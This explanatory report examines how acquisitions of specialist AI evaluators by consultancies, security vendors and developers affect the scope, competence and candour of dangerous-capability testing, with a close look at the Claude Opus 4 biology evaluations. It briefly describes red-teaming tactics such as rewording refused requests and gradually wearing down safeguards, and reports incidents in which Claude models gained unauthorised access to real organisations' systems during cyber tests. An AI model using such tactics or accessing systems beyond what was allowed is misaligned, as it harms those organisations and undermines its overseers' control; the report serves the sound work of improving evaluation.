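# How the purchase of specialist dangerous-capability evaluators by large firms affects the quality of AI evaluations

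## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what makes one good?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example through a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The companies that build the most capable models, known as developers, include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They run these tests before releasing a model, and they also bring in third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that design, run, grade or review the tests. There are few such organisations, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the dedicated staff of the specialist non-profits and government institutes at probably a few hundred people.

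Since 2024, consultancies, security vendors, developers and holding companies have bought several of the specialist testing firms. Governments, customers and the public mostly cannot run the tests themselves, so they have to rely on the results that others report. Whether a change of owner makes those reports more or less reliable depends on how the tests work and who pays for them.

### How evaluators test a model

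The cheapest method is a set of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, covers practical laboratory work with viruses, and an evaluator can compare a model's score with human experts' scores. But the score describes the model on its own. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) argues that question sets do not show whether a beginner can get expert help from a model and apply it through a long, complicated piece of work.

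Agent tasks, in which the evaluator gives the model tools and a goal and records whether it achieves the goal, come closer to testing real action. In cybersecurity, the usual task is "capture the flag", where the model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These exercises can easily end up measuring skill at puzzles instead of real offensive ability. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises reviewers to check which of the two an exercise tests.

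In red teaming, experts try to make a system do harmful things or show its weaknesses. They reword requests that the model has refused, or gradually weaken its safeguards over a long conversation. The results depend heavily on who does the testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few people combine skill at drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a subject such as pathogens.

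An uplift trial compares how well people do a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without a model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of computer-based biology tasks to novices, some with large language models and the rest with only the internet. The novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat internet-using experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a question set, which tests the model alone, can give quite a different impression of a model from an uplift trial.

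Trials in a physical laboratory are much harder to run. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) asked people with no laboratory experience to carry out a complex procedure. Some had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and others had only the internet. The study was too small to produce a statistically significant result. The largest public randomised trial of novices in this area, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, came out only in February 2026. It used independent judges, and its analysis plan was registered before anyone knew which participants had had access to the model.

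None of these methods can prove a model safe. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do.

### From a test result to a release

Developers have tied their release decisions to capability thresholds they set themselves. In the two-stage process the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer's staff first test whether the model crosses a threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, they add safeguards, test those, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

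Testing may take few resources at first and more later. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), starts with preliminary tests and moves to in-depth ones if the first tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The evaluators then train the model further on extra material (fine-tuning) or give it tools, so that they don't underestimate what it can do.

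The public learns about these evaluations mostly from the system card, a report that the developer writes and publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. The developer often describes an outside evaluator's work only briefly, and sometimes doesn't name the evaluator.

### What outsiders do

"Tested by third parties" can mean several different jobs. An outside group may write a test for the developer's staff to run. It may run its own tests on a model the developer has given it access to, as the non-profit METR and the UK AI Security Institute do. It may only grade the model's answers, for example by judging whether a laboratory protocol written by the model would work. Or it may run no tests and instead review whether the developer's evidence supports the conclusion. METR did this for a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and outside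 reviewers criticised drafts of OpenAI's risk assessment for its gpt-oss model.

In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck Shlegeris mainly distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. Shlegeris suspects that the two need very different skills and doubts that one organisation should do both. If that is right, a purchase that improves a firm's testing may do little for its ability to find flaws in a developer's argument.

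Outside experts may also support a developer's own testing without giving a verdict, which the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. They might design a specialised test for the developer's internal use or provide extra help during a busy period. This can improve the developer's testing a good deal, but it isn't an independent check.

Assessors of general-purpose AI models have great discretion over method, which gives them ways to bias the outcome, according to the *Position Statement* of interface, a European think tank. The statement cites this as a reason not to leave testing to developers, who would be designing and grading the tests of their own models. An outside evaluator with the same discretion and a reason to please the developer could bias a result in the same ways.

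### Who pays, and who grants access

Under the client-pays model, the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator, as is common in financial auditing and credit rating. AI evaluators are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluation can become rubber-stamping when evaluators compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many evaluators are also small, which makes them vulnerable to financial dependence on those companies. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists both the evaluator's fee and its sale of other services to the developer as possible conflicts of interest.

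The crudest form of the problem is a fee that depends on the verdict, which is easy to forbid. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coordinating body of evaluators, calls for such a ban. It is much harder to stop an evaluator from considering its chances of winning the next contract.

An evaluator that refuses the developer's money still depends on the developer, because before release only the developer can provide the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model, information about it, and time. "Black-box" access lets an evaluator send queries and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and the ability to fine-tune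 the model on chosen data. "White-box" access exposes all of the internals. Each step up lets an evaluator find things that the level below would miss, but also increases the developer's risk of leaking trade secrets.

Outside evaluators have had little time to test models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research, a specialist in deceptive model behaviour, and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or re-run failed tests. Until recently, outside evaluators also often tested only the final version of a model, just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses dangers that arise earlier,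 while the developer is using the model internally.

Some evaluators have since gained deeper access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's, an arrangement known as embedded assessment, though Anthropic still picked the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, but Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation.

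### Scope, competence and candour

Accounting researchers have debated a similar problem for decades. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the joint probability that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this as one of the field's two most cited definitions. The other, from DeFond and Zhang (2014), is "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which is harder to break into components.

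DeAngelo's version separates failing to notice a problem from failing to report it, which need different remedies. Anthropic similarly says that evaluators need expertise and independence. Expertise helps an evaluator find a danger, and independence makes it easier to report one.

Judging an AI evaluation has to start with what it covers. Developers and evaluators settle this in private, one-off contracts, which can leave out a danger entirely. In another area of AI, New York City's 2021 law requires audits of automated hiring tools, but it appears to be too narrowly drawn to change what employers do, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). More skilful or more honest auditors would not fix the law's narrow scope.

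Quality is then the product of three probabilities:

quality = scope × competence × candour

Scope is the chance that a danger falls within the evaluation's agreed coverage. Competence is the chance that the evaluator finds a danger that is within scope. Candour is the chance that the evaluator reports a danger it has found, plainly and to those who need to know. DeAngelo's definition includes only competence and candour, and this report adds scope. Competence depends partly on the time and access the developer allows, since the same team will find less in a week of black-box queries than in a month with fine-tuning.

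Suppose two firms work under identical contracts. One is skilled but guarded. It finds 80% of the dangers within scope and reports 60% of those it finds. The other is less skilled but frank, finding 50% of the dangers and reporting 95% of those. These numbers are invented.

| Of 100 dangers within scope | Skilled, guarded firm | Less skilled, frank firm |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 80 | 50 |
| Reported | 48 | 47.5 |
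| Found but not reported | 32 | 2.5 |
| Missed | 20 | 50 |

The skilled firm delivers 48% and the frank firm 47.5%, a negligible difference. If the contracts covered only half of all dangers, both figures would halve.

Suppose a large company buys the frank firm and pays for better laboratories and more staff, so that it finds 80% instead of 50%. The purchase improves quality only if candour stays above about 59% (47.5 divided by 80). Consolidation can therefore raise competence, lower candour and leave quality unchanged, so anyone who looked at only one of the two could misjudge the purchase.

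The single percentage doesn't show how serious the dangers were that a firm failed to report properly, or what happened to them. The guarded firm knows of 32 such dangers. If it told the developer privately and the developer fixed them, the public is better off than if nobody had noticed. If the developer released the model anyway, the public has a dangerous model with a clean report. A firm could also report small problems, leave out the one that would delay a release, and still have a respectable average.

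### Where the comparison with auditing breaks down

An accounting breach is a departure from written rules, and it can come to light later when companies restate their accounts, regulators bring cases or shareholders sue. Rajgopal and colleagues were able to collect allegations against auditors from such cases. Even so, assessments of audit quality differ. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, consider audit opinions extraordinarily accurate, while the head of the US audit regulator called a 46% rate of deficiencies in its inspections "unacceptably high".

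Evaluators of AI often have no agreed fact to check against. Organisations differ on what counts as a dangerous capability, and Brundage and colleagues found that the criteria for passing or failing a model often go unstated. Better access does not necessarily resolve the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible readings, and researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. Whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen is hardly an easier question. An outside reader will therefore struggle to tell whether a mild conclusion reflects honest doubt or deference to a client.

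DeAngelo's definition also does not penalise false alarms. An evaluator that declared every model dangerous would score perfectly on competence and candour, even though its findings would be useless. Charnock and colleagues count both overestimated and missed dangers as errors, and expect evaluators to make fewer of both with more time and access.

Some false alarms come from incentives. If an evaluator marks a developer down for refusing access, developers have a reason to grant it, but the rating is no longer the evaluator's best estimate of the risk. Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, which grades developers on safety. It initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff trusted the ratings less as a result. A firm that sells protection against a danger may also gain when an evaluator it owns finds that danger.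 So if an evaluator reports fewer dangers after being bought, it may have become less candid, or it may have stopped raising false alarms.

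## Which evaluators have been bought, and who is left?

Since April 2024, larger companies have bought or agreed to buy at least seven firms that test AI systems. Only two, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty, tested for catastrophic dangers, and Faculty also did a lot of ordinary AI consulting. The other five mainly tested or monitored everyday AI products, such as workplace chatbots and software agents. Counting all seven therefore overstates the consolidation of dangerous-capability evaluators.

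| Buyer | Firm bought | Date, and price if reported | What the firm tested | What became of the team or product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte (consultancy) | Gryphon Scientific | Announced April 2024 | Biological and chemical dangers, including those from AI | Staff joined Deloitte |
| Accenture (consultancy) | Faculty | Completed March 2026 | Dangerous capabilities in part; mostly an AI consulting and software business | Became part of Accenture |
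| OpenAI (AI developer) | Promptfoo | Announced March 2026 | Security of companies' AI applications | Team to join OpenAI, tools to go into its business platform |
| CrowdStrike (security vendor) | Dreadnode | Agreed November 2026, $95 million | Weaknesses in models and agents before deployment | Testing to go into CrowdStrike's Falcon platform |
| CrowdStrike (security vendor) | Fiddler AI | Agreed November 2026, $400 million | Behaviour of AI agents before and during use | Product to become Falcon Observe |
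| Anaconda (software supplier) | Enkrypt AI | August 2026 | Security and compliance of business AI | Technology added to Anaconda's platform |
| Beacon (holding company) | Haize Labs | September 2026 | Models and safeguards for developers; AI systems for large businesses | Team became Beacon's AI research group |

Most of the buyers did not disclose their prices. CrowdStrike was among them, and the two prices in the table come from a Wall Street Journal report cited in Otto's *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (2026). CrowdStrike expected both deals to close in its fiscal fourth quarter. The figures in secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026) indicate that its third quarter ended on 31 October, so the fourth runs to the end of January 2027. Neither deal appeared to have closed by early December.

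There are certainly other purchases of this kind. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, tracked 13 deals involving AI companies in 2025, up from eight in 2024, but did not count evaluators separately.

### What the buyers were after

Deloitte wanted Gryphon for much more than AI testing. Gryphon had spent two decades advising government and commercial clients on biosafety, biosecurity and emergency preparedness. When Deloitte (2024) announced that it had acquired "substantially all of the assets" of the firm, it mostly discussed federal health work and preparing for outbreaks, though it also described Gryphon as a leader in understanding how AI changes biological and chemical threats. One of the few teams able to test models for biological dangers was sold as part of a government consulting business. Faculty's sale was roughly similar, in that dangerous-capability testing was a small part of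 what Accenture bought.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo had little to do with catastrophic dangers. Promptfoo makes software that companies use to find flaws in the AI applications they are building, and over a quarter of the Fortune 500 use it, according to OpenAI (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) also describes a product for corporate customers. The software checks for problems such as data leaks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). OpenAI planned to build these tests into Frontier, its platform for companies running AI agents, and to keep developing the free open-source version. Outsiders can still run the open-source tests on any model they can access, but OpenAI will now employ the people who maintain them.

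Dreadnode is harder to classify. Its platform runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents, ranks the problems it finds by severity and matches them to common security standards. CrowdStrike (2026) presented the purchase as a way to find and fix weaknesses in a customer's AI before it goes into use. This tests whether someone can attack an AI system, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation in cybersecurity tests whether the AI system can attack someone else. The skills overlap, and a firm of professional attackers could probably do both, but CrowdStrike is paying for tests of whether its customers' AI can be attacked.

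Fiddler is even further away. It records what agents do and why, so that a company can explain the agents' decisions to its board or a regulator. If the reported prices are right, this record-keeping business sold for about four times as much as the testing business. It is hard to conclude much from that without the two firms' revenues, but it fits with where most of the commercial demand seems to be.

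The types of buyer overlap more than the table suggests. CrowdStrike has its own AI models, called SafeMind, and said that buying Dreadnode and Fiddler would strengthen them, as Alspach (2026) reported in *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*. The buyers are also merging. Three weeks after announcing those deals, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, another large security company, for about $43.9 billion in shares, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026).

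Anaconda supplies companies with tools for building software, and is neither a consultancy nor a security vendor. It bought Enkrypt AI to add security, governance and compliance features, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). This is an ordinary product acquisition and probably doesn't affect who can test a model for biological or cyber dangers.

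### Haize Labs stops working for developers

Haize Labs did red teaming and safeguards work for the leading AI developers. It also sold evaluation and monitoring software to large enterprises and helped small businesses for free. On 17 September 2026 Beacon, a Toronto holding company, announced that it had bought the firm. Haize's team became Beacon's applied AI research group, and Leonard Tang, Haize's chief executive, became vice president of AI research, as Dina (2026) reported in *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500'*.

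Beacon buys software companies in fields such as recreation, utilities and manufacturing, and rebuilds their products with AI. Its 45 companies have more than 22,000 customers, "from campgrounds to construction companies". Tang's new job is to run the AI system that Beacon installs across the group. Tang explained the sale by saying that the largest corporations would have plenty of AI anyway, and that making AI useful to the rest of the economy was harder. Beacon can afford the team. It had raised more than $500 million in a year, according to *Beacon Raises $225 Million Series C* (Chowdhry, 2026).

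Beacon's purchase of Haize leaves fewer people to carry out evaluations, because the staff who used to test for developers now have other work. Beacon, a holding company that sells software to campgrounds, has no obvious reason to pressure its evaluators for a flattering report on a new model from Google or Anthropic. The sale might not change the scope, competence or candour of the evaluations that still take place, but competence will fall if a developer replaces Haize with a weaker team or with nobody.

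Haize was not a biosecurity firm, and most of what it sold was for ordinary products, which limits what the public lost. But it did work on model safeguards, which release decisions can depend on. Haize may also have been leaving this work already, in which case Beacon sped up a move the founders had begun. AI Engineer's directory entry, *Haize Labs*, describes the company as a builder of AI agents for enterprises, with testing as one part of the package.

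### How concentrated is the testing?

A purchase can leave the number of organisations that test models unchanged. After Deloitte bought Gryphon, developers could still hire much the same people under a different name, so there were as many suppliers as before, though one fewer was independent. The Haize sale removed a supplier. CrowdStrike's two purchases put two firms under one owner, although both mainly serve ordinary businesses. Counting deals hides these differences, so it helps to look at who does the testing.

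The best evidence is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. It linked every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal to the developer, which leaves about 166 external ones, an average of just over two per system card.

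The study found that there are few outside evaluators and that the same ones appear in the system cards of several developers. A single purchase could therefore affect the testing of several companies' models. Some evaluators received funding from a developer they were helping to evaluate. Funding came repeatedly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

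The study covered only what evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be more outside testing than it counted. It gave every evaluation equal weight, whether it was a short set of questions, a months-long uplift trial, or a test unrelated to catastrophic harm. The study gives a good idea of how few outside evaluators a buyer would need to acquire to matter, but because it didn't track changes of ownership, it doesn't show whether the purchases since 2024 have made the field more concentrated.

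Research on benchmarks, the published question sets that many developers share, also finds concentration. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) compared a Stanford database of AI models with a registry of benchmarks. It found that model development had spread to more countries and organisations, while influence over benchmarks had become more centralised. Three countries produced 83% of the benchmarks. The study also estimated each benchmark's authority and calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.89, on a scale from 0 (all benchmarks have equal authority) to 1 (one benchmark has all of it). In the study's simulation, concentration fell when more new benchmarks entered. But the study covers benchmarks of all kinds, and writing an influential set of questions differs from being hired to test an unreleased model.

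Outsiders are much more active where they don't need a developer's permission. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, another ICML study, examined evaluations of bias, privacy, environmental costs and similar matters in 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 248 outside sources. It found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. The two ICML studies collected their material differently, so their totals aren't comparable. But plenty of people are willing to evaluate AI when they can, and the contrast suggests that outsiders are scarce in system cards partly because they lack access and specialist skills.

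### Who is still independent

Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as specialist evaluators. None of the four appears to have been sold, but they differ greatly in legal form and funding sources, which affect how easily someone could buy them.

METR is a non-profit that runs on donations. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and discloses that these companies have given it access to models and free usage. METR's founder wrote earlier, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR has since tightened its rules, and now refuses all donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR's *Why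 donate?* says that independent funding lets METR choose the most promising research, and lists among the results a pilot report on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

An evaluator's independence depends on more than money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access that an evaluation needs. The paper counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but counts credits from a provider as only partly so. By that standard, METR has strong control over its funding and weaker control over its model access, which developers can still withdraw.

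Apollo Research has moved in the other direction, from charity to company. It began in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money and legal matters for a new project. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records its start-up funding. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, saying that demand for its evaluations was growing too fast for a non-profit to meet. The new company bought the intellectual property it needed from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuer. It raised a first round of investment led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a separate arm to sell safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents.

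To protect its mission in the new structure, Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and a sixth if the board grows that large, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo. But the board has three seats, so one mission director can be outvoted. Apollo did not describe any power to block a sale, though it said it was still working on further safeguards. Philanthropists still pay for some of its governance and research.

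Irregular, an Israeli start-up founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, tests whether models can, for example, get past antivirus software or run a cyberattack on their own. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and annual revenue in the millions from work with developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 Startupim, a start-up directory, listed it as having 125 staff, which is large for a specialist evaluator, and recorded no sale of the company. But its independence may well be temporary, because venture investors generally get their money back by selling the company or listing it on a stock exchange.

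SecureBio, which helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, is a charity. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists $548,000 for SecureBio in a 2023 funding round from Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who funds much AI safety work. Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining AI models, and FAR.AI, which does safety research and red teaming, are also non-profits. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025.

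Charities have no shares to buy, which gives METR, SecureBio, Transluce and FAR.AI some protection that Apollo and Irregular lack. But a charity can still sell its assets or transfer its work to a new company, as Apollo's case shows, and its staff can leave for better-paid jobs.

Charities can also depend on the same few donors. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, helped to start Apollo and is a principal supporter of FAR.AI. In October 2026 it gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a research organisation best known for measuring AI progress. Epoch AI's *Support us* also lists paid projects for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one for METR. Epoch isn't mainly a dangerous-capability evaluator, but its accounts illustrate the funding pattern in the ICML study. If one large foundation changed its priorities, several separately owned organisations could be in difficulty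 in the same year.

Government institutes are the other alternative, and nobody can buy them, but fewer have real testing capacity than a membership list would suggest. Adan and colleagues reviewed three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten public AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model itself.

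### New evaluators

Irregular and Apollo were founded in 2023, shortly before the first purchase in the table, and Transluce in 2024. Given these new evaluators and the money flowing into FAR.AI, outside testing as a whole has probably grown since Deloitte bought Gryphon, although there are no good figures for total staff over time.

The most prominent recent entrant is Accenture, the large firm that owns Faculty. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how Anthropic has worked with Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice, and warns that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the practice's independence. The new practice gives developers another supplier, but Accenture's purchase of Faculty has left one fewer specialist evaluator independent of a larger business.

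The gains also differ by type of danger. Irregular has the money and staff to expand testing for cyber attacks, and METR and Apollo both study what happens when AI agents act against their developers' wishes. Evaluation of biological dangers has had no comparable investment. Of the independent evaluators named here, only SecureBio specialises in it, and the best-known firm that did the same work now belongs to Deloitte.

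## What happens when one firm employs the few experts who can test for a danger?

Carrying out a plan for a biological weapon to see whether it works would be unsafe, so an evaluator has to judge the plan on paper. This takes someone who has done similar laboratory work and knows where it usually goes wrong. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and can't easily write it down. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that the experts it surveyed generally considered tacit knowledge important, though some thought people overstated it as a barrier.

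Secrecy makes suitable evaluators even scarcer. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic admitted that it had a limited understanding of who might build advanced biological weapons, what abilities they would need, and how those abilities translate into real risk. It attributed this partly to restrictions on access to information. People with security clearances may know more, but they can't always share it. For example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration began evaluating Anthropic's models for nuclear dangers in 2024, but gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance.

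Good counts of these experts are hard to find, but system cards suggest how few a developer may use. Anthropic's most demanding biology red teaming of Opus 4 relied on one expert for two days. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), lists more than a dozen expert red teamers but only two people with experience defending against chemical weapons.

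In cybersecurity, the scarce skill is writing the tests. A computer can grade a capture-the-flag exercise, but building a realistic one takes someone who can break into well-defended systems. Evaluators have to compete on salary for these people with banks, governments, security vendors and developers. The same demand also attracts investors, while few private customers want to pay for knowledge of biological weapons. This probably explains why Irregular has raised so much more than the biology evaluators.

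Tests also wear out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a test question separates the best AI models from one another:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't distinguish between them. The last term, z, is how familiar models or their developers have become with the question, for example because it appeared in training data. As c rises, old questions stop being useful, and fewer and fewer people can write the harder ones needed to replace them. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost of replacing questions rises ever more steeply, but this follows from their assumption that harder questions cost disproportionately more to write. Their labour-market data covers more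 than a thousand professionals and comes from micro1, a vendor of expert labour, which benefits if customers believe that experts are scarce.

The Virology Capabilities Test has already lost its usefulness in this way. Human experts scored an average of 22.1% on it, and by May 2025 Anthropic considered it saturated because even its previous model had outscored them.

### The biology tests of Claude Opus 4

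Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of safeguards and security measures than it had used before. Its policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic described ten biology evaluations in the model's system card, and outside experts contributed to all of them.

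| Evaluation | Outside evaluator | Its part |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial on planning to acquire a biological weapon | Deloitte | Graded the plans |
| Red teaming for ASL-3 | Deloitte | Probed the models for three days and reported on the risk |
| Long-form virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Helped develop the tasks |
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | Wrote the test |
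| Knowledge of biological weapons | Deloitte | Wrote the 33 questions |
| Evading DNA synthesis screening | SecureBio | Wrote the test |
| LAB-Bench, a public set of laboratory questions | FutureHouse | Wrote the test |
| Creative biology | SecureBio | Wrote the questions |
| Short computational biology tasks | Faculty | Helped develop the tasks and analyse the results |
| Red teaming for the next level, ASL-4 | One unnamed expert | Probed the models for two days |

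Deloitte, which had bought Gryphon a year earlier, took part in four of the ten. SecureBio also took part in four, including one with Deloitte, so seven of the ten involved at least one of them. Faculty was still independent at the time.

The uplift trial shows how much can depend on a grader. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric covering the key steps. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for people with Sonnet 4, and 63% for people with Opus 4.

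Anthropic measured uplift by dividing the average score with the model by the average score without it. For Opus 4, those averages were 63 and 25, which gives 2.52. Anthropic reported 2.53, presumably from unrounded scores. It had decided beforehand that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would create significant additional risk.

If Deloitte had marked the control group 2.5 points lower, at 22.5%, the result would have reached the 2.8 limit. A stricter rubric would probably lower both groups' marks, but taking 3.9 points from everybody would also have reached the limit, since 59.1 divided by 21.1 is 2.8. A generous rubric that gave everybody ten extra points would have cut the uplift to about 2.1. The ratio for the same plans changes this much because a few points are a large share of 25 but a small share of 63.

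Chance could have had a similar effect. Anthropic reported a margin of ±13 points for both groups. If that is the standard deviation among nine participants, the standard error of the control group's average is about 4.3 points, more than the 2.5 points between the result and the limit. If it is the uncertainty of the average, the result is even less certain.

Deloitte changed its rubric between rounds of testing. Under the new rubric, the figure for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53 times. Revising a rubric is often sensible, and scoring the older model on the new one let readers compare the two models. But judging whether the new rubric was better takes similar expertise, which few people outside Deloitte have. Anthropic also did not say whether the graders knew which plans came from people with access to Claude.

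The result of 2.53 was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it close enough that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. A rubric that produced 2.1 would have made that argument harder, so Deloitte's marking mattered to the decision even though the score was below the limit.

Deloitte's red teamers also reported substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the path to a biological weapon, while they found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker and similar to its predecessor. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them. This is good evidence that a purchase by a large consultancy doesn't always stop an evaluator from reporting unwelcome results. But it is only one case, and other results pointed the same way, including Opus 4's better scores on the long-form virology tasks. Anthropic also wrote the published summary of Deloitte's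 findings.

On Deloitte's own question set, by contrast, Opus 4 beat human experts on only 17 of the 33 questions, compared with 18 for the two previous models and a threshold of 27. Anthropic considered these scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. If Anthropic had bought only the question set from Deloitte, it would have seen no sign of progress. Using several methods can catch some errors even when the same firm provides all of them.

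### When several tests share an error

Several tests give more assurance than one only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose two tests each have a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss it 12% of the time. If the tests always fail together, both will miss it 20% of the time, so the second test adds nothing. In general, for a miss rate p and a correlation r, the chance that both miss is p² + r × p(1 − p).

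Evaluations written by the same team can share the same errors. If a team wrongly believes that a particular laboratory step will stop almost any novice, it will write questions about that step, give it a lot of marks in a rubric, and keep returning to it in red teaming. The results will agree with each other, and a developer could easily mistake this agreement for strong evidence. Anthropic was unsure in 2025 how much hands-on skill mattered compared with theoretical knowledge, so a mistake of this sort is quite possible.

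Major developers share the Virology Capabilities Test through the Frontier Model Forum, so a flaw in it would affect several companies' results at once. This risk doesn't come from ownership, since SecureBio, which helped develop the test, is independent. But consolidation can make shared errors more common if two previously separate teams adopt one owner's methods.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had searched for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed a similar one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and traced all four to evaluations that the same outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet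 access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.

The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. By then it had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed the set containing this incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The fault was in how the tests were set up and had nothing to do with who owned the partner. But using one supplier for several evaluations meant that the same kind of mistake could occur in all of them, and a second supplier would have been less likely to make the same one.

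### Losing the second opinion

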